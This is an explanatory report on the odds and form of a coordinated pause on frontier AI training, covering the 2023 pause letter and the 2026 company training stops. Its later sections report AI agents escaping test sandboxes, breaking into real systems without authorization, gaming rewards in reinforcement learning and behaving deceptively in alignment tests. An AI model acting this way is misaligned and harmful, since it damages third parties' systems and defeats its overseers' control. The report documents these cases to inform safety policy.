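# How likely a coordinated pause on frontier AI training is, and how long it would last

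## What would count as a coordinated pause?

A coordinated pause on frontier AI training is a temporary stop that binds at least two competing developers or countries at the same time. It covers the training of frontier models, which are those at or near the highest general capability reached so far. American companies, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build the leading models, and Chinese developers are some months behind. People who want a pause argue that safety research, security and law need time to catch up with the models. Critics reply that a pause would delay large benefits and hand the lead to whoever kept training.

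An open letter in March 2023 brought the idea of a coordinated pause to wide public attention. *Coordinated Pausing*, by Alaga and Schuett, describes an early scheme in which developers would test their models for dangerous capabilities. A developer whose model failed would stop certain research and development, and other developers would also pause once notified. Quartz (2026) reported that in June 2026 Anthropic called for a mechanism that would let leading developers and governments slow down or temporarily pause together. Individual companies held back training runs and releases during 2026, but as of early December nothing obliged their rivals to stop at the same time.

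Estimates of the chance of a pause differ partly because people disagree about which part of the work would have to stop.

### How developers make a frontier model

A model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and a training run is the computation that sets them. Pretraining comes first and is usually the largest stage. The model learns from a vast body of text and other data, mostly by predicting what comes next, and the run can occupy thousands of specialized chips for weeks or months. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, such as writing a program that has to pass a set of tests, and the training process adjusts the parameters to make rewarded behavior more likely. A company can repeat this later stage on the same pretrained model to produce several improved versions without pretraining a new one.

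Before a full-scale run, researchers train small models and test methods to decide which ones to scale up, and the supply of chips limits how many they can try. In the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a mathematical model of how AI speeds up AI research, computing for experiments becomes the tighter bottleneck as AI takes over the coding. Once a model is finished, the company uses it to write code and help with experiments for its successor. The company releases the model to customers last, and may delay the release.

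A rule could halt any one of these activities and leave the rest running. A halt to releases keeps a model from the public but not from the developer's own researchers. Under a halt to pretraining, reinforcement learning and experiments could continue, perhaps with more chips than before. When Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model in November 2026, a commenter on StanislavKrym's post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether the company had just finished a round of pretraining and would have spent those weeks on later stages anyway. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) includes a much broader option, which would require companies to devote all their computing to inference (running finished models) for outside customers, leaving none for training or experiments.

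Rules about training need a threshold, which lawmakers often set as an amount of computation. The size of a training run is its total number of FLOP, or arithmetic operations. As a rule of thumb, pretraining a standard language model takes about six FLOP per parameter per token (a word or piece of a word) of data. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens therefore needs about 6 × (10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

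That run would fall just short of 10²⁵ FLOP, the compute threshold in an Anthropic proposal for national regulation, as described in The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. The proposal covers only developers that cross the threshold and either earn more than $500 million from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. It would require them to disclose and report rather than stop training, but a pause could use the same kind of threshold. FLOP are easy to count but a poor measure of capability, because better methods get more capability from the same computation. Anthropic therefore proposed reviewing the criteria at least once a year and eventually moving to thresholds based on capability.

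### Whom it binds, what it stops, who enforces it and what ends it

Proposals differ on four dimensions, but the number of competitors bound is the one that makes a pause coordinated. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a three-step plan that begins with a commitment by Anthropic alone, then adds coordination among companies in democratic countries, and finally coordination with authoritarian governments. Each later step brings in competitors who could otherwise pull ahead. Amodei estimates that only a few months usually separate the US frontier companies from one another, and that their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to twelve months (ABC News, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, 2026). A company that pauses alone for longer than its lead can therefore expect to lose that lead.

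A coordinated pause could limit computing power instead of banning training. Continuations' *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence* proposes a deal between the United States and China that would limit how many gigawatts of additional data centers anyone may build. One option Lifland and colleagues describe would keep training legal but restrict the chips available for it. A company might have to give at least 70% of its computing to outside customers and at least 25% to safety work whose code and results it publishes, leaving at most 5% for everything else.

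Enforcement can rest only on a company's word. A stronger arrangement puts auditors inside the company to check how it uses its computing power. Lifland and colleagues would ideally regulate risk itself, with licensed outsiders judging whether a company stays below, say, a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month, though they concede that such judgments are subjective and easy for a government to abuse or mishandle. The strongest form is inspections and penalties between states. On Manifold, a site where people bet play money on future events, the question *Will there be an international moratorium on frontier AGI development* requires a binding halt with real enforcement, such as chip controls, inspections or sanctions.

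A pause may end on a set date, when a condition is met, or when something replaces it. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that Anthropic's pretraining delay is set to end in January 2027, but that the company will extend it if its progress on security and alignment falls short. Anthropic's separate hold on the general release of new frontier models has no end date and will last until its misuse classifiers, which detect harmful requests, improve. Lifland and colleagues treat their full stop as a stopgap until rules that allow training to resume are in place.

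The table places two real measures and two hypothetical ones on these dimensions.

| Example | Whom it binds | What it stops | Enforcement | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delayed release (Anthropic, 2026) | One company | General release of new frontier models | The company's own decision | Better misuse filters |
| One company's training stop (Anthropic, 2026) | One company | Pretraining of the next model | The company's own decision | January 2027, or later if the work falls short |
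| National compute threshold (hypothetical ban above 10²⁵ FLOP) | All large developers in one country | Training runs above the line | A national agency with audits and penalties | A date in the law, or a new threshold |
| Enforced treaty (hypothetical) | Several countries and their developers | Training above an agreed limit | Chip monitoring, inspections, sanctions | Terms that the parties negotiate |

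The compute threshold and the treaty would both be coordinated pauses. A national law would also qualify, even without a foreign partner, if it stopped at least two competing frontier developers. Anthropic's training stop is a pause but not a coordinated one, and its delayed release does not stop training. Separate stops by different companies are not coordinated either. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September 2026. Anthropic delayed its own pretraining two months later, but neither decision bound the other company.

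### Pause, pacing and waiting period

A pause is a temporary stop, of any length, to training above a stated line. Pacing is broader and covers any deliberate measure that delays frontier capabilities, including slowing training without stopping it. Some writers use the words as opposites. Amodei's September essay says that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". *The Pacing of the Frontier*, by thezvi, quotes Daniel Eth, who likens a pause to stepping on a car's brakes and pacing to not adding a giant rocket engine.

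A waiting period is a form of pacing that does not restrict training itself. For a fixed time after a new frontier model is ready, its developer may not use it to build more capable models. The rule targets recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help make the next generation. Amodei has suggested a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days to begin with, and Anthropic has adopted one of 14 days as an experiment. Lifland and colleagues have floated a far longer version, in which companies could not use a model for AI research until perhaps nine months after it finished training.

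Company leaders disagree on what to call their own actions. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced the six-week pretraining delay but called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". By contrast, after OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause its own training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

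Forecasting questions need a firmer definition than this, so they use resolution criteria, written conditions that determine whether a question settles as yes or no. On Kalshi, a US exchange where people trade contracts on future events for real money, the *AIPAUSE* contract pays out if any one of xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic or DeepMind has paused development or training on any model, or any other AI research, "for safety reasons". Kalshi determines this from company releases and reporting by *The New York Times*. Anthropic's delay fits that wording fairly well, although a trader could object that a company cannot pause a run it has not started.

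The same delay would fall far short of a yes on Manifold's question, which requires either that the United States, China, the European Union and the United Kingdom all adopt the moratorium, or that a smaller coalition adopt it and commit to enforcing it against outsiders, with credible threats of escalation. If the intent to enforce is unclear, the question resolves to no by default. A headline about "the odds of an AI pause" could be based on either question.

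### Reading a market price or a panel forecast

A Kalshi contract pays $1 if the event happens by the deadline and nothing otherwise. Suppose it trades at 30 cents. Someone who thinks the chance is 40% expects to gain 10 cents per contract (0.40 × $1 − $0.30) and has a reason to buy, which pushes the price up. Someone who thinks the chance is 20% has a reason to sell, which pushes it down. The price tends to settle where buying and selling balance, so people read 30 cents as a probability of roughly 30%.

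A market price is only a rough guide to an event's probability, partly because fees and the cost of tying up money distort it. At 4% interest, a guaranteed dollar seven years from now is worth about 76 cents today, so a contract that pays a dollar then if an event with a 30% chance happens might trade near 23 cents on an exchange that pays no interest on the stake. The price in a market with few traders may also reflect little more than their moods, and the Manifold moratorium question had only nine traders.

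In a forecasting panel, an organizer asks selected people for their probabilities and pools the answers, without any trading. The panel behind the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* includes AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with strong records of accurate prediction). The wording of a question matters as much in a panel as in a market. The AI Futures Project cites a 2023 survey of AI academics in which the median date for human-level AI was 2047 or 2116, depending on the definition.

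Pooling forecasts can also hide disagreement. Macroscopic Ventures commissioned forecasters at the Swift Centre to estimate how much deliberate pacing might delay advanced AI. Oscar reports in *Expert forecasters estimate a 19% chance of deliberate pacing delaying TED-AI* that four forecasters gave a 25–30% chance that government-mandated pacing would cause at least one month of delay, and four gave 55–70%. A simple average of the eight answers would fall between 40% and 50%, a range that contains none of them.

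A probability of a pause means little without a deadline, a scope and a minimum length. The deadline matters because a forecaster who thinks an event has a steady 2% chance of happening each month should give it about a 22% chance of happening within one year (1 − 0.98¹²) and about a 70% chance within five years (1 − 0.98⁶⁰). Scope matters because a stop at any one of four companies is much easier to bring about than a stop across several major powers. Kalshi's rules set no minimum length, so as worded, a one-day stop could count as much as a two-year stop.

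### Why forecasters also measure delay

The Swift Centre panel estimated the chance that pacing would delay TED-AI by at least 1, 6, 12 and 24 months, rather than how many weeks training would stop. TED-AI (top-expert-dominating AI) is AI at least as good as the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The term comes from the AI Futures Project, and *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) uses the same definition for artificial general intelligence (AGI). In the group's forecasts, TED-AI comes after the superhuman AI researcher, a system that can fully automate AI research, and before superintelligence, which would far exceed the best humans. The forecast date for TED-AI is less certain than the date for automated research, because the group describes its step from research ability to general ability as "very rough".

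The length of a pause can differ greatly from the delay it causes, because work that the pause does not cover continues. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) used the group's forecasting model to estimate the effects of both of Anthropic's measures. The six-week pretraining delay pushed back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, which Lifland thinks is a slight underestimate. A 14-day waiting period pushed back TED-AI by about four weeks, assuming Anthropic maintained it throughout the rapid advance that the model predicts. The shorter measure has the larger effect because it recurs with each new AI model and delays the use of AI to improve AI. These estimates come from one model and are very uncertain, but they show that length alone, as in "a six-week pause", does not fully describe a pause.

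A definition based on delay also includes measures that nobody would report as a pause. Some Swift Centre forecasters thought voluntary safety and pacing measures might already have guaranteed a month of delay.

The drawback is that nobody can observe a delay. It is the gap between the date when TED-AI arrives and the date when it would have arrived without the pacing, and the second date can only be estimated. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) provides one such baseline, with forecasts that assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. A panel can work with this kind of baseline, but an exchange needs something its staff can check, such as a company's announcement that a training run has stopped.

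## Did AI developers slow down after the March 2023 pause letter?

No frontier developer announced a pause in response to the letter. Google was training its Gemini model during the six months that followed, and by outside estimates, the largest version took more than twice as much computation to train as GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. It is harder to tell whether the letter slowed OpenAI. Sam Altman said in April 2023 that the company was not training GPT-5, but it likely had reasons other than the letter.

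### What the letter asked for and who signed

The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* is dated March 22, 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. The institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It wanted the pause to be "public and verifiable" and to include all key actors, and it said governments should impose a moratorium if the labs could not arrange the pause quickly.

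During the pause, the laboratories and outside experts would write shared safety protocols for independent auditors to oversee. Systems that followed the protocols had to be safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". Other AI research could continue, including work to make existing systems more accurate and trustworthy. The institute also wanted new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, liability for harm and public money for safety research.

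The letter now has 31,810 signatures. Early signatories included Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. On March 29, Fortune (2023) reported that OpenAI, Microsoft and Google had not yet commented. The early list was unreliable because the letter spread on social media before its planned release and pranksters added people who had not signed. The institute later said it had verified the names at the top.

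The people who could have ordered a stop at the largest laboratories did not sign the letter. Metaculus' *At the end of May 2023, will these individuals' signature be in*, a forecasting question about the letter, closed on May 31 with the answer "no" for Altman, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Sundar Pichai of Google and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta. Musk was the only signatory who would soon run a frontier laboratory, xAI.

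### What the developers did next

The table covers the six months in which the letter asked developers to pause, and the year after. The last column gives training compute in units of 10²⁵ FLOP, as estimated by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models. The estimate for GPT-4 is 2.1.

| Developer | March 22 to September 22, 2023 | The following year | Estimated compute (10²⁵ FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
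| OpenAI | Added plug-ins to ChatGPT; said it was not training GPT-5 | GPT-4 Turbo (November 2023), GPT-4o (May 2024) | 2.2, then 3.8 |
| Google DeepMind | Released PaLM 2; was training Gemini | Gemini 1.0 Ultra (announced December 2023), Gemini 1.5 Pro (February 2024) | 5.0, then 1.6 |
| Anthropic | Released Claude 2 | Claude 3 Opus (March 2024), Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 1.6, then 3.6 |
| Meta | Released Llama 2 | Llama 3.1 405B (July 2024) | 3.8 |
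| xAI | Musk announced the company in July | Grok-1 (November 2023), Grok-2 (August 2024) | 3.0 for Grok-2 |

None of the five companies released a model above GPT-4's estimated compute during the six months, but this is weak evidence about whether they paused training. Companies test a finished model for months before release, and OpenAI waited more than six months to release GPT-4. A pause in training would therefore have shown up later, as a gap in releases in late 2023 and 2024.

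Frontier AI training showed no visible pause after the March 2023 letter. Google told its developer conference in May 2023 that Gemini was still in training, and The Decoder expected Gemini later that year (*GPT-5 is "nowhere close," says OpenAI chief Sam Altman*, 2023). Google announced it in December. By August 2024, all five developers had released a model with more estimated training compute than GPT-4. Across the industry, Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* shows roughly two new models a month above 10²⁵ FLOP during 2024.

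The six months after the letter are weak evidence of whether Meta and Anthropic would pause, because their models were still below GPT-4's level, the limit the letter proposed. The largest Llama 2 model has 70 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 2 trillion tokens. At roughly six FLOP per parameter per token, that is 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (2 × 10¹²) = 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP, about one twenty-fifth of GPT-4's training compute. The first Anthropic model on Epoch AI's list of runs above 10²⁵ FLOP is Claude 3 Opus, released a year after the letter. A pause at GPT-4's level would have held back OpenAI while the developers behind it caught up.

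Musk's company, xAI, benefited because the letter asked for a pause only on systems more powerful than GPT-4. xAI announced its plans less than four months after the letter, and its first models were well below that limit. But Grok-3, released in February 2025, used an estimated 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute, more than twenty times as much as GPT-4.

A second check is to compare the largest model of 2023 with the long-run trend in training compute. Epoch AI found that the compute used to train the largest models had been growing about four- to fivefold a year. Starting from GPT-3, which used 3 × 10²³ FLOP in May 2020, the largest model at that pace would have used 4 to 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP by December 2023. Gemini Ultra, at an estimated 5 × 10²⁵, falls inside that range. If growth had stopped across the industry for six months, the expected range would be about half as high, because fourfold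 growth in a year is twofold growth in half a year. That would put it at roughly 2 to 4 × 10²⁵, below the estimate for Gemini Ultra.

The comparison is slight evidence against a pause. Epoch rates its Gemini estimate as low-precision. That estimate relies partly on benchmark scores, and Epoch's estimates from such scores are off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Epoch also fitted the growth rate partly to models released after the letter. The data from before GPT-3 alone are consistent with growth of anywhere from threefold to sevenfold a year. Figures like these would probably show a two-year halt, but they would not show a six-month delay at one company.

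### Was OpenAI holding back GPT-5?

The best case for the letter's influence rests on what Altman said that spring. On April 13, three weeks after the letter, he told an audience at MIT that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and "won't for some time", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman Says There’s No Chat GPT-5 to Worry About…Yet*. On May 16 he told a Senate subcommittee that OpenAI had no plans to train GPT-5 in the next six months, according to the transcript in the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 118-037*. In June, Business Standard's *OpenAI not training GPT-5 for now, will take a lot of time* (2023) quoted him as saying the company was "nowhere close to the start".

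At face value, the leading laboratory did not work on its next flagship model for almost eight months after the letter was published, until at least mid-November. This was longer than the minimum pause the institute requested.

But Altman never gave the letter as the reason. His remark at MIT corrected an early draft of the letter, which had wrongly stated that OpenAI was already training GPT-5. In the Senate, he rejected a "calendar-clock pause" and said that OpenAI saw nothing "that would stop us from training the next model". If OpenAI had changed its plans because of the letter, it could easily have pleased its critics by saying so.

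OpenAI also chose which model to call GPT-5. According to a *Wall Street Journal* report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Next Big AI Effort GPT-5 is Behind Schedule and Crazy Expensive*, the company had been working on GPT-5 since GPT-4's release. By December 2024 it had carried out at least two large training runs for the project, code-named Orion, and executives would decide whether the result was smart enough to be called GPT-5. They eventually released Orion as GPT-4.5 (Fortune, 2025).

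The *Journal* reported that one test of Orion's design, a training run known as Arrakis, took place in mid-2023, within the letter's six months. The Information reported instead that engineers began work on Arrakis in late 2022 to make ChatGPT cheaper to run, and that OpenAI had dropped the launch by mid-2023 because the model ran less efficiently than expected. On either account, OpenAI was developing a new model around the time of Altman's denials. Neither account shows that Arrakis was more powerful than GPT-4, so OpenAI may still have stayed within the letter's terms.

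The lack of a GPT-5 training run has more ordinary explanations, such as OpenAI's usual pace. Nearly three years passed between the releases of GPT-3 and GPT-4, so starting a successor within a few weeks of GPT-4's release would have been unusually fast.

Chips were also scarce. Altman told the senators that OpenAI was "so short on GPUs" that it would be better if people used its products less. He was answering a question about addictive design, so his remark is evidence that OpenAI was short of chips for serving customers. It does not show that a training run was waiting for hardware, although training and serving use similar chips.

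Altman said in June that OpenAI was also still working on the new ideas GPT-5 would need. *OpenAI’s Sam Altman says giant A.I. models are over* (Meyer, 2023) gave another reason to hesitate, reporting that Altman doubted that making models ever larger was still the way forward.

OpenAI's internal schedule from before March 22, 2023 would largely settle whether the letter delayed its training. The letter would be a plausible cause if OpenAI had planned a large run for that summer and postponed it afterwards, but it made no difference if OpenAI had always planned to start in 2024. Records of chip use would help show whether OpenAI chose to leave chips unused or had none to spare from customers and small experiments. If the run began as soon as a new data center opened, that would also suggest that hardware determined when it started. OpenAI has not published any of this information.

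Events after the six months favor the ordinary explanations. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5, released almost two years after GPT-4, used only about three times as much computation. Fourfold growth a year would have produced about a fifteenfold increase. The estimate is imprecise, but a six-month pause could explain only a small part of a gap that large. The *Journal*'s account of disappointing training runs and a shortage of good data fits the gap better.

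### Why no company stopped

The institute had no power over the companies, and its letter named nobody to check that they had stopped. In the same week, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group, asked the US Federal Trade Commission to halt new GPT releases, but the commission did not. The US government also did not impose legal restrictions on large training runs before 2025, the deadline in Manifold's question *Will the US government commit to legal restrictions*.

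Even a company willing to pause would have struggled to tell which models the letter covered. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) suggested a compute threshold as one way to define "more powerful than GPT-4". But OpenAI had kept GPT-4's training compute secret, citing competition and safety, so its rivals could not know what number to stay under. A threshold based on capabilities is also hard to follow, because developers find out what a model can do only by training and testing it. At the hearing, Altman called a compute threshold the easiest basis for licensing but preferred one based on capabilities.

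Competition was the deeper obstacle. The institute believed that the companies would like to pause but felt pressure to keep going, and that a public commitment by all of them would relieve that pressure. Such a commitment would be enough if each company were content to stop once it knew the others had, but if any preferred to keep training while its rivals paused, someone would have to impose penalties. The 2023 episode cannot show which was true, because the companies never exchanged promises. Google had particular reason to keep going, since it was behind OpenAI and had a model in training that might close the gap.

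### Objections and the institute's replies

Critics asked what six months could achieve. Altman asked the senators, "Do we pause for another six?" and argued that audits and safety standards mattered more than a date. The Future of Life Institute agreed that the reforms it wanted would take longer than six months. It hoped a pause would build political will and give companies time to agree on how to proceed more safely.

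That exchange depended partly on whether six months was a fixed term or a minimum. The letter set a minimum of "at least 6 months", but the institute's own FAQ, nine days later, described a pause "for 6 months". In September, the Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023) treated the term as over. A year after the letter, the institute's executive director, Anthony Aguirre, again wrote "at least six months" in *The Pause Letter* (2024). The original letter also implies a condition for resuming, since the new protocols were supposed to make systems safe, but it never states that training must stay paused until they exist, so Altman's question about what would come next was fair.

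Another worry was that other countries would catch up. The institute replied that six months was too short for that, and that nobody would win by building a system they could not control. The first point is reasonable when the other country is a year or more behind, but less so for a company with a close rival.

Some critics thought the letter fed hype about AI or drew attention away from existing harms, such as discrimination. The institute answered that if very capable AI was possible, the consequences were too serious to ignore, and that it also supported work on present harms. Altman made the narrower complaint that the letter left out safety problems in what OpenAI was building "on top of GPT-4". He probably meant the plug-ins, which let ChatGPT browse the web and use other software. He was right on that point, because a halt to training new models would have left those products on the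 market.

Christina Montgomery of IBM told senators that she was "not sure how practical" a pause would be. The Future of Life Institute, which published the letter, cited as a precedent the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists agreed on safety rules for recombinant DNA after halting some experiments. One weakness of the comparison is that the biologists stopped their own work, whereas most signers of the 2023 letter were asking others to stop.

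The signatories did not all want the same thing. Gary Marcus, a psychologist and AI critic who had signed, told the Senate that he took the letter "spiritually, not literally". He wanted a moratorium on releasing systems to very large numbers of people without outside review, and was not sure that training GPT-5 needed to stop. The Future of Life Institute acknowledged that not every signatory agreed with it completely. The large number of signatures is therefore better evidence of broad concern than of broad support for a halt to training.

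### From a pause letter to a call for prohibition

On May 30, 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei all signed it, though none of them had signed the pause letter two months earlier. The statement required nothing of their companies. Altman had also told the Senate that a new agency should license the most capable systems and be able to withdraw the license. The lab heads were willing to endorse the concern, and in Altman's case regulation, without agreeing to a pause.

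Governments moved towards disclosure and testing. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to tell the government about training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP and to share the results of safety tests, but it did not require anyone to stop training. The threshold was nearly five times GPT-4's estimated training compute, and as of late 2024 Epoch AI's *Large-Scale AI Models* contained no model believed to exceed it.

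President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025. Grok-3, the earliest model above the threshold on Epoch's list, came out the next month. The order also covered runs in progress, so xAI may have had to report Grok-3 while training it. In Europe, the AI Act set a lower threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, above which developers have extra obligations from August 2025, but it does not ban training larger models.

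Aguirre welcomed the new rules in March 2024 but concluded that companies had not paused and had, if anything, sped up. He argued that lawmakers would have to impose safety "from the outside". The institute's next major appeal reflected that view.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute released the Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. The statement has 134,015 signatures on the institute's website, about four times as many as the 2023 letter.

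The new appeal has no six-month limit and states what would have to happen before development could resume, which answers Altman's 2023 question. But its threshold is even harder to apply than "more powerful than GPT-4". It concerns a kind of AI that did not exist when people signed, and a developer could keep training larger models while maintaining that none was superintelligent. Turning the statement into a pause on frontier training would require a lower threshold that inspectors could check before a training run began.

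## How much did the training stops of 2026 slow AI development?

OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their training in 2026, something no frontier developer announced after the 2023 letter. The stops probably delayed advanced AI by days or, at most, a few weeks, because the companies continued the rest of their work. The largest unknown is a training run that OpenAI put on hold in the summer without saying when it would start.

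### The July incidents and the employees' letter

The stops followed a series of incidents with AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on their own using tools such as a web browser. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a sealed test environment through an unknown software flaw and then broken into Hugging Face's systems. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reports that OpenAI brought in Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to examine the breach. Redwood concluded that the agents were trying to get a high test score, not pursuing a longer-term scheme.

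The disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records, and on July 30 it reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the models were being tested without their usual cyber safeguards, and an outside evaluator's faulty setup had left them connected to the internet. The testers had told the models they had no internet access. Anthropic thinks the models may have explained away evidence that their targets were real, and says they were willing to do harm to complete a narrow task.

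On August 4 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported a separate incident from one of its own cybersecurity tests, during which Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly did things online that the testers had not authorized. In that case the testers had deliberately given the model internet access.

Employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), in the middle of these disclosures. The programmer Simon Willison dates it to July 28 and reports 1,324 signatures; it now has 1,386. Dario Amodei signed, as did Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" needed to pace automated AI development, but they did not ask any company to stop training.

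Nolan attributes the letter to the wave of incidents, but Anthropic and the UK institute had not yet reported theirs, and the signatories stated a different concern. They feared that companies were close to automating AI research and that progress could then become too fast for anyone to understand or control. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, commented that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". Three weeks later, OpenAI announced that it had unilaterally stopped part of its training.

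### What OpenAI and Anthropic halted that summer

OpenAI's first stop came immediately after the Hugging Face breach. The company stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It restored a restricted way to run code fairly quickly and then reviewed the other workloads one by one.

On August 7 OpenAI determined that Astra, an unreleased model that had played no part in the breach, might have "Critical" cybersecurity capabilities. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, committed the company to pausing development at that level while it worked out further safeguards.

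On August 18, OpenAI described its main stop in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). For two weeks it did no reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, while staff strengthened the research environments and expanded monitoring. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold while researchers carried out smaller runs and looked for more evidence that the models behaved as intended. Many Astra workloads also waited until OpenAI could move them to more secure systems. OpenAI did not announce any halt to pretraining.

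OpenAI gave no date for starting the largest run. Lotz reported that the company delayed training its most powerful models in September, which suggests that this hold, or a similar one, lasted into the fall.

OpenAI's explanations differ slightly. According to Fortune, the company told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", while Altman said the breach had forced the pause. In its written statement, OpenAI gave both the breach and Astra's abilities as reasons, the explanation that best fits the order of events.

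OpenAI's new monitoring rules may eventually slow it more than its two-week stop did. It now monitors all reinforcement learning and testing that involves tools, for any model at least as capable as Sol, one of its existing models. OpenAI estimates that this adds roughly 20% to the computing that the monitored models use. With a fixed number of chips, it could do about 17% less of that work (1 − 1/1.2), whereas two weeks is about 4% of a year. The comparison is rough because the overhead varies and applies to only part of OpenAI's computing, but the overhead continues for as long as the rules do.

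Anthropic's stop was probably smaller than OpenAI's. Anthropic paused external cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models and, briefly, its own tests. For several weeks it also paused training in "higher-risk" reinforcement learning environments, the simulated settings in which a model attempts tasks. By August 31 most reinforcement learning had resumed, but some environments still needed a manual review or a better monitor. Anthropic did not say how much of its training the pause affected. *Anthropic has some alignment problems*, a post on the forum LessWrong, described the pause as similar to OpenAI's but smaller. Anthropic released a new model, Fable 5.1, around that time, though the model had probably finished training earlier.

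Both companies concentrated on reinforcement learning because they suspected it caused some of the bad behavior. A model can learn to earn rewards by cheating, and may then carry that habit into other tasks. Anthropic tested this by training a model in 80 environments where cheating had occurred or was possible. In simulations, that model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems. None of the publicly available Claude models that Anthropic tested in the same simulations misbehaved as much.

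Anthropic had already slowed some work before July. In February it discarded three days of reinforcement learning on Mythos Preview after the model began gaming its rewards. In April it froze changes to its training environments for about a month and moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Mills and Sabin, 2026) describes that reassignment alongside the summer pauses. The reassignment was not a response to the July incidents, since most of the teams had met the conditions for returning to their old jobs by early summer.

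### A shelved model and Anthropic's November measures

In September, Amodei published the first of two essays on pacing. It proposed a three-step plan, and Anthropic committed to the first step, which was for companies to let in outside evaluators with nearly the same access as employees. By November, METR, SecureBio and Accenture had evaluators inside the company, according to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026).

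OpenAI's next setback was a shelved release, which did not in itself halt training. On September 28 Reuters reported, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), that the company had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorized tasks. OpenAI released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November (Zvi Mowshowitz, *AI #195*, 2026), so customers waited at most about two months longer for a new version.

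In his second essay, on November 30, Amodei explained that Anthropic had delayed pretraining mainly to better secure its model weights (the parameters a thief would need to copy the model) and improve alignment. He said that no incident had prompted the decision. The company had already paused general releases and temporarily limited its own employees' use of one frontier model. It also moved more than 100 technical employees from frontier development to alignment and other safety work, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026).

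The last measure was the experimental 14-day waiting period for each model that advances the frontier. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the wait could grow longer.

Some coverage confused these measures. Johnson, for example, describes a six-week delay to the release of Anthropic's latest model, but the six weeks apply to pretraining. The pause in releases has no fixed length.

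Amodei presents all this as an alternative to a halt, which he considers "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, that the benefits are great, and that he believes AI can be built safely. If Anthropic came to believe otherwise, he writes, "we would stop". Lifland disagrees and would pause AI research and development as soon as possible to allow time for an international agreement.

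The table sets out what each company stopped and what it kept doing.

| Company and date | What stopped | What continued | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July | Frontier models running code or using internet tools in research clusters | Other research | Varied; some code execution soon resumed |
| OpenAI, summer | Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release | Smaller training runs and tests | Two weeks |
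| OpenAI, summer | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Smaller training runs and tests | No end date given |
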